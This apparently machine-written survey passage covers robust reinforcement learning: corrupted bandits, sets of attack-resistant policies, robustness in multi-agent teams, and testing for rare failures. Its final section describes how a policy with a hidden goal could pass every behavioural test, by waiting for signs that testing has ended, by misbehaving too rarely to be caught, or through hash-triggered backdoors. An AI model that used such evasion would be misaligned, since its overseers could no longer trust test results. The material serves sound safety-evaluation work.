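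C = Σₜ maxᵢ | altered reward of arm i − original reward of arm i |

where the sum runs over rounds. If an adversary completely reverses the reward of one arm in 100 rounds, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, then C = 100.

A small C can make an ordinary algorithm fail. One standard method plays all the arms in turn and drops those that appear worse. An adversary who corrupts a number of early rounds proportional to log T can make it drop the best arm, and because the method never plays a dropped arm again, it cannot correct the mistake.

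Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of this method in parallel. Each successive copy receives a smaller random share of the rounds, so it learns more slowly but also meets less of the corruption. When a slow copy rules out an arm, the faster ones drop it too. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

Σ (KC + 1)/Δᵢ

The algorithm doesn't need to know C, but a designer who knows it can remove a factor of about K log T from the corruption term.

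Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduce this to

KC + Σ 1/Δᵢ

again without constants and logarithms. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an arm. It works in periods of increasing length, bases each period only on the one before, and plays apparently bad arms a few times in every period. Early corruption therefore has a limited effect later. With five arms, gaps of 0.1 and C = 100, the corruption term is 20,000 in the first bound and 500 in the second.

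Lykouris and colleagues prove that any algorithm that keeps the logarithmic rate on clean data must, in the worst case, have regret that grows in proportion to C, even if it knows C. Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm has a bound that grows only like √C when C is large. This is consistent with the limit because the bound is on pseudo-regret and counts the corrupted losses as real. Regret measured by the original losses can be up to 2C higher, which makes the growth linear.

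Other researchers have extended the model, for example to arms compared in pairs and to several learners who share data. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends it to ranked lists, such as search results. None of this applies directly to a robot, because a robot's actions change the situations it meets later. But a designer can treat each trained policy as an arm and each episode as a round.

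### A small set of policies

Liu and colleagues do exactly this with their prepared set of K policies, which is meant for attacks on a robot's observations. The robot draws a policy at the start of each episode with a probability proportional to

exp(η · R̂(π))

where R̂(π) is the estimated total return of policy π so far, calculated with the same correction for unobserved rounds as in the bandit algorithm, and η controls how fast the probabilities change. If an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per episode over T episodes is at most

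2H √(K log K / T) + Gap

The gap is the most that a policy outside the set could gain over the best policy in the set, against any single attacker. A larger set makes the gap smaller but takes longer to search.

To keep the set small, Liu's group include only non-dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. Rely, Check and Solo are all non-dominated because each is the best choice with some partner. The algorithm adds one policy at a time, searching for the pair of new policy and attacker that gives the new policy the largest advantage over the best existing one. The search therefore covers weak attackers as well as strong ones.

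The group tested sets of five policies on four simulated robots and compared them with WocaR, reportedly the most robust earlier method on most of these tasks.

| Robot | WocaR, no attack | Set of policies, no attack | WocaR, strongest attack | Set of policies, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| Halfcheetah | 6,032 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
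| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

The set does better in all eight comparisons. The Halfcheetah result under attack could easily be due to chance in the 50 test episodes, and the reported spread covers variation between episodes, not between repeated training runs. Still, the Walker2d result is hard to explain if each gain in protection requires a fixed loss of nominal performance. The earlier method was evidently far from the best available compromise, so both could be improved.

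The robot may need up to 800 episodes to settle on the best policy. The theorem guarantees even less. With five policies, it limits the average regret over 800 episodes to the gap plus 20% of the maximum return. Reducing the 20% to 1% takes about 320,000 episodes.

Preparing the set roughly doubles the running time compared with earlier methods. Liu's group also prove that some tasks need enormous sets. In their example, which has two states and two actions, any set of fewer than 2^H policies leaves a gap of at least 1/4, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about a million policies. In the experiments, three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods, so the example may not be representative of ordinary robots.

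### Does robustness carry over in teams?

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement of how protections relate in teams. The study used three training algorithms on 18 tasks involving robot hands, groups of small drones, traffic lights and power-grid voltage. Its first author also led the work on EIR-MAPPO.

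The study includes 13 disturbances. Six alter observations and six alter actions. Each of these 12 uses random noise, a simple worst-case attack or a trained attacker, and is applied either weakly to all agents or more strongly to one. The last disturbance changes physical properties such as mass, and the study keeps the worst result of 50 trials. The study measures robustness, the return while the disturbance continues, and resilience, the return after it stops, when the team is left in a bad state.

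They also varied 15 training settings one at a time, which gave 34 versions. With five random seeds, 18 tasks and 27 tests (one without a disturbance, 13 of robustness and 13 of resilience), this makes

5 × 18 × 34 × 27 = 82,620

Most of these reported experiments are repeated tests of the same policies. The study involved training 3,060 policies and took about 230,000 GPU-hours.

The teams that cooperated best also tended to be the most robust under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more harmful. A designer who expects only slight sensor noise may therefore do well enough by improving ordinary performance.

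Robustness carried over poorly between kinds of disturbance. Teams that coped well with altered actions did not reliably cope well with altered observations or changed physics. Teams also ranked differently under weak disturbances to every agent than under a strong disturbance to one agent. The paper's conclusion that these kinds of robustness are "uncorrelated" is too strong, because its tests show only that correlations are lower between groups of disturbances than within them. The test across observations, actions and physics also seems to use 156 data points, although 13 disturbances form only 78 pairs. If it counted each pair twice, the result is less certain than it appears.

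A more important limit is that Li and colleagues trained the main set of policies without disturbances. The study therefore shows which policies happen to be robust to which disturbances, but not whether training against one threat makes a team worse at handling another. Tramèr and Boneh's experiments do test this for images.

### Training choices that helped everywhere

In 9 of the 18 tasks, the training settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Several changes improved cooperation, robustness and resilience together:

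- Keep the version with the best combined score during training, because robustness can continue to change after ordinary performance has levelled off.
- Let the critic network learn faster than the policy.
- Use Leaky ReLU units in the network. Ordinary ReLU units can fall silent in training and then switch on unexpectedly under a disturbance.
- Give agents with different jobs separate networks. Sharing one network helped mainly when the agents were alike.
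- Encourage more exploration in MAPPO and HAPPO, two of the three algorithms.

Two common techniques did harm on average: GAE, which smooths the estimates of how good each action was, and PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets. Both helped with simulated walking robots in further tests on standard benchmarks, so whether to use them depends on the task.

The third algorithm, MADDPG, handled altered actions better than the other two, which handled altered observations better. Li's group attribute its strength to the random noise it adds to its own actions throughout training. If so, the noise had the effect of training it under a mild form of actuator failure.

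With the best settings for each task, cooperation improved by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. These figures are probably optimistic, since the group seem to have chosen the settings using the same scores they report. The settings also helped ERNIE, a method that trains for robustness directly. As with Walker2d, the default policies were not very good, and a designer can improve them before accepting any trade-off.

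### Depending less on history

A team of N members has 2^N − 1 possible groups of faulty members, or 1,023 for a team of ten. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) avoids listing them. Its method, MIR3, trains the team without any adversary and changes only the reward:

r − λ · I(h; a)

I(h; a) is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions. It measures how much the actions depend on what the agents have observed, and it is zero if they act the same way whatever they observe. If an agent uses two actions equally often, and its history always determines which one it takes, the value is 0.69. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty.

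A faulty teammate influences an agent mainly through what the agent observes, so an agent that reacts less to its history is harder to mislead. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the penalised reward is a lower bound on a combined score for normal play and play under the worst attack. This bound is a good reason to try the penalty, but a designer can't use it to predict the return under attack.

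In six StarCraft battles, MIR3 withstood a newly trained adversary better than four methods whose training accounted for adversaries, without losing ordinary performance. The battles included extra friendly units because a team with one hostile member couldn't otherwise win. When ten real robots had to gather in one place, MIR3 scored 14% higher than the best competing method.

MIR3 increased training time by 3% to 17%. In the gathering task, the fastest rival method took 2.5 times as long to train as MIR3. However, MIR3 is sensitive to the value of λ. In the battle used to tune it, 0.0005 worked best, and higher values made both ordinary and robust performance collapse because the agents could no longer use their histories.

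According to the MIR3 paper, worst-case training may work better than MIR3 when there are only a few threats. MIR3 may also conflict with EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL, because it penalises actions that depend on history, which those methods use to work out which teammate has changed sides. The paper's comparison did not include either of them, so it is unclear which approach protects a team better or whether they can work together.

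### Dividing a training budget

Designers still have to decide how much training each threat deserves. The following procedure is a reasonable one, though nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. Improve the ordinary training settings first, then test the policy against every threat.
2. Estimate the average loss from each threat as its likelihood times its harm. For a threat that adapts, use the likelihood once an opponent has found an attack that works.
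3. Run a short training trial for each threat, and test the result against all the others and in ordinary conditions.
4. Divide most of the remaining budget according to what the trials gained, and keep a reserve for attacks that appear later.

A simple formula helps with the last step. Suppose that after b hours of training against a threat, the remaining loss is proportional to A/b, where A is the loss from step 2. The total loss is lowest when one more hour of training would reduce it by the same amount for every threat. This happens when A/b² is equal for all threats, so the hours should be proportional to √A. The following example divides 600 training hours for a warehouse robot.

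| Threat | Likelihood per mission | Harm | A | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A motor fails | 2% | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| Another company's robots get in the way | 20% | 20 | 4 | 200 |
| Somebody attacks with a method known to work | 9% | 100 | 9 | 300 |

If attacks have occurred in only 0.1% of missions, a designer who relied on that record would set A to 0.1 and allot 57 hours to attacks. The difference between 57 and 300 hours comes entirely from whether the designer expects the threat to adapt. The 9% is a guess, so it makes sense to try other values. If the trials show that the loss doesn't shrink like A/b, the designer should use the measured gains instead.

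Adaptation also affects how to spend the hours. For random faults, the robot should practise each fault in proportion to its likelihood and harm. Against an attacker, it should practise mainly against the worst attack found so far, and most of the time should go into finding worse ones. In the Go experiments, the search for attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. At that ratio, 284 of the 300 hours would go to searching for attacks.

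In the step 3 trials, progress against one threat may keep undoing progress against another. If so, more hours may not help, because it could be impossible to protect against both at the assumed budgets, as it was for the robot with one strong reading. The money would be better spent on another independent sensor or a reliable way to tell which threat is present.

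## Testing whether the protection holds

After training, the designer needs evidence that the protections work, and each threat requires a different kind of evidence. A tester can simulate random faults and count how many cause failures, but this sample is likely to miss the cases an attacker would look for, and an agent's hidden goal may not show up in any test.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot completes 3,000 independent runs, with faults drawn at their real rates, and never fails. If its failure rate were p, the probability of such a record would be

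(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% at p = 0.1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n runs without a failure put the limit near 3/n, so a claim that is ten times stronger takes ten times as many runs.

Suppose one starting position in 10,000 makes the robot fail. The 3,000 runs include it with probability 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%, so about three testers in four would see no failure. The limit of 0.1% is still correct for random starts, but an attacker who can choose the start will make the robot fail every time.

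Sampling also requires a lot of testing when failures must be very rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of safe driving. By the rule above, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that the crash rate is below one per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 miles an hour would take nearly seven years to cover that distance, and strictly speaking the company would have to restart the count whenever it changed the software.

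Comparing two policies takes even more runs, because the tester must estimate each failure rate, not just put a limit on it. With k observed failures, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√k, so a precision of 10% requires about 100 failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that fails in 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. At that rate, observing one failure takes about 2,800 runs on average, and observing 100 takes about 280,000.

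### Searching for rare failures

Uesato's group wanted to find such failures without running millions of episodes. In their two simulated tasks, an agent had to drive a car on randomly generated tracks without hitting a wall, or keep a humanoid standing from a random initial posture. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the typical humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes. Even a test as long as the training would have found no failures about 7% of the time, and most tests are much shorter.

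Their method relies on a failure predictor, a network that estimates the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The final agent fails too rarely to supply examples for it. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker:

1. Record the starting conditions and outcome of each training episode, along with how far training had got.
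2. Train the predictor on these records.
3. Draw many possible starts, and run the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. Repeat with new draws until the agent fails.

| Task | Episodes per failure, random testing | Episodes per failure, with predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Each entry is a median over five agents, so the last column is not exactly the ratio of the other two. For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes.

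The method assumes that the final agent fails in much the same way as its weaker predecessors. The predictor could not learn about a weakness that first appears late in training, or a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the records. Uesato's group also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often worked well, but it found no failures in one humanoid agent, because the agent had learned to handle those conditions and still failed on others.

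Finding a failure doesn't show how often failures happen. *Importance sampling* estimates the rate by testing dangerous starts more often than they occur and then correcting for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ c(x) · P(x)/Q(x)

Here c(x) is 1 if the run from start x fails and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the normal probability of that start, and Q(x) is its probability in the test. Suppose 1% of a robot's starts are on ice, and it fails on 1% of those and nowhere else. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 3,000 ordinary runs would contain 0.3 failures on average. If half of the 3,000 runs start on ice instead, about 15 should fail. Each failure counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 15 × 0.02/3,000, which is the correct 1 in 10,000. With this technique, Uesato's group could estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three from 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed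 510,000.

The estimate goes wrong if the test undersamples some of the real failures. Suppose the robot also fails, very rarely, on dry floors. Each dry failure counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, or 99 times as much as one on ice. Most tests will contain no dry failures, so their estimates will be too low, but a test that contains one will give an estimate more than six times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the test produces more failures than before.

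### Rare-failure search since 2018

Later work has extended these methods to language models and commercial vehicles. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models on many variations of school maths problems. The failures clustered on a few inputs, and for one model and one type of problem, 82% of them occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Kim's group used the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the sampling towards inputs that have already caused failures. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling for the same precision, but for another model the reduction was only 4 to 16 times. Failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 even among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate.

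However, the group excluded combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to observe. Uesato and colleagues had argued that the cross-entropy method would not help in such cases, because it needs some failures to start from. The savings therefore may not apply to the most reliable systems, where testers need them most.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random noise, the truck never crashed. The group then tried two search methods, each with 1,000 training episodes:

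- Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary by reinforcement learning to choose noise that causes a crash but is otherwise as likely as possible. The truck crashed in 94.6% of 300 test runs.
- Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise patterns found so far. The truck crashed in nine of 300 runs. In four of these it could not have braked in time, and Warner's group attribute the other five to the planner.

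These percentages describe the search methods, not how often the truck would crash on the road. The adversary's crashes required less likely noise and mostly followed a single pattern, while the generative model found more likely and more varied crashes. Warner's group also chose the noise to represent the worst that a sensor specification would allow, and did not check the results against real driving.

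Aircraft collision avoidance was one of the first uses of adaptive stress testing. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) acknowledges that stress tests and estimates of failure probability may miss some scenarios, so they can't guarantee performance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses small tests to predict how a model will behave over the number of queries it will receive in use. It assumes that future queries will resemble those in the test, but an attacker can send queries that don't.

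### The high-stakes reliability experiment

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research used human attackers for both training and testing. A language model continued a story by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character, with a missed injury standing in for a catastrophe.

The group attacked the classifier in three rounds and added the successful examples to its training data. First, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased them. Finally, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements.

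| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Attacks took twice as long but were still easy. A contractor using the tool could find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day instead of 37. The random sample was too small to show whether ordinary reliability had improved. It contained 2,447 injuries, which people found by labelling more than 100,000 passages, and the two misses among them are compatible with any miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Much of the reliability came from a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless passages. Ziegler's group could accept this because a story can continue in many ways, and readers rated the filtered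 stories about as highly as the unfiltered ones.

Adversarial training did not eliminate the failures. The contractors' examples were often borderline, but when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found passages with direct injuries that the classifier accepted. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the results were a little disappointing and that other kinds of attack would probably still work. He also wished the group had used a narrow definition of injury for testing and a broader one for training, which would have left a safety margin.

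Using trained networks as attackers allows much larger tests. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained attackers to corrupt the observations of simulated robots. They found that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one defence often produce a weak one against another, so they used 2,328 attackers per agent, where earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. If one setting in a hundred yields an attacker that works, and the settings succeed or fail independently, 30 attackers will all fail 74% of the time and 200 will all fail 13% of the time.

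The truck experiments were just as sensitive to settings. When Warner's group raised the adversary's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001, the share of episodes ending in a crash fell from 96% to 3%. A tester who tried only the higher rate might have concluded that the truck was safe.

### A test protocol

A full test has six steps:

1. Freeze the final policy and run it without faults or attackers.
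2. Inject faults at rates and in places that training did not include.
3. Train fresh attackers against the frozen policy, and state how much compute they used.
4. Train agents with goals of their own against it.
5. Enter the results of every defence against every attack in one table.
6. Add a defender that knows the threat in advance, as an upper reference.

The run without faults shows how much the protection lowers performance in normal use. In the other runs, the tester should vary how long faults last and raise the fault rate from zero to well above the measured rate. If training covered the failure of each motor separately, the test can disable two at once, or start the fault while the robot is on a staircase. The tester should record the return both during and after the fault, since Li and colleagues describe some teams that fail during a disturbance but recover well, and others that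 perform well during it but recover poorly.

The attackers must be new because a defence can beat every known attacker and still lose to a new one, as the Go defences did. Readers can interpret "no attacker won more than 5% of games" only if they also know how many attackers there were, what the attackers could observe, how many settings the tester tried, and how the attackers' compute compares with the policy's. Running the same attack on an undefended policy also helps, because if the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended policy is only weak evidence that the defence works.

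Agents with other goals may find different weaknesses. *Learning to Contest* (2026) tests cooperative agents by training free-riders against the finished policy, both alone and in coalitions. A lone free-rider did the most damage, because larger coalitions left less cooperation to exploit. On the paper's measure of exploitation, where lower is better, agents trained against a free-rider that learned scored about 1.2 to 1.5, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 for agents trained against a fixed one.

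The full table matters because defences tend to do best against the attacks their designers had in mind. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier methods for protecting teams did well against their own attacks and much worse against its new one. The paper's own defence did well against both, but it had trained against the new attack. Here is an invented table for a warehouse robot, with the percentage of jobs it completes:

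| Policy | No threat | Unseen faults | Attacker from training | Fresh attacker | Rival with its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96 | 61 | 12 | 8 | 70 |
| Trained on faults | 95 | 84 | 15 | 9 | 72 |
| Trained on an attacker | 90 | 66 | 88 | 31 | 74 |
| Trained on both | 91 | 81 | 85 | 40 | 76 |
| Told the threat in advance | 96 | 88 | 93 | 48 | 90 |

The third policy looks well protected against attack, but its score falls from 88 to 31 against a fresh attacker. The last row shows what might fix the remaining problems. Against the rival, the policy trained on both threats scores 14 points below the informed defender, so learning to recognise the rival could help a great deal. Against the fresh attacker, the gap is only 8 points and even the informed defender fails more than half the time, so the designer may have to change the robot or its surroundings instead. The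 informed defender's score is a useful reference but not a strict upper limit, as in the BATPAL experiments.

### Signs of false robustness

Several common practices make a policy look more robust than it is:

- The test uses only the attacker from training.
- The attackers stopped early, while their win rate was still rising or during a plateau like the cyclic attacker's in Go.
- The tester chose the best saved version of the policy using the test faults. Suppose 20 versions each complete 80% of jobs in the long run, and each gets 100 test runs. The best of them will score about 87% by luck. The tester should choose the version on one set of faults and report its score on another.
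- There were few training runs. If a method produces a bad policy one time in five, three runs will miss the problem 51% of the time, and five runs will miss it 33% of the time.
- The report gives only averages. If five policies score 94, 95, 95, 96 and 20, their mean is 80 and their median is 95, and neither reveals the policy that scored 20. The worst score does, and with more policies the tester can report CVaR.

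The number of training runs matters most for claims about a method. A designer who will deploy one policy should test that policy, even if other policies trained with the same method have done well.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

In his interview with Filan, Ziegler describes two ways a policy with a hidden goal could pass every test. It could wait for a clear sign that testing is over, or misbehave at random but too rarely to show up in the tests. For example, a policy that misbehaves in one run out of a million has a 0.3% chance of being caught in 3,000 test runs, but a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once in a million runs after deployment.

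A trigger can also be practically impossible to find by trial. Filan recalls an example from the Redwood paper in which a model misbehaves only when a hash of its input (a scrambled code computed from the input) begins with 80 zeros. If the trigger needed only 40 zeros, about one input in 1.1 trillion would set it off. A test of a billion inputs would have less than a 0.1% chance of including such an input, but a fleet of 10,000 robots, each making 50 decisions a second, would meet one about every 25 days. Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any efficient test of behaviour, so better search doesn't remove the problem.

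Behavioural tests can put an upper bound on how often a policy misbehaves under the tested conditions. The bound applies in deployment only if the conditions there are the same and the policy can't tell deployment from testing. Testers can make this more plausible by using recorded inputs from real use and by continuing to check random samples after deployment. But no number of passed tests can establish that a policy has no hidden goal. Evidence about that has to come from how the policy was trained or from its internal workings. If neither settles the question, the designer can restrict what the policy is able to do.
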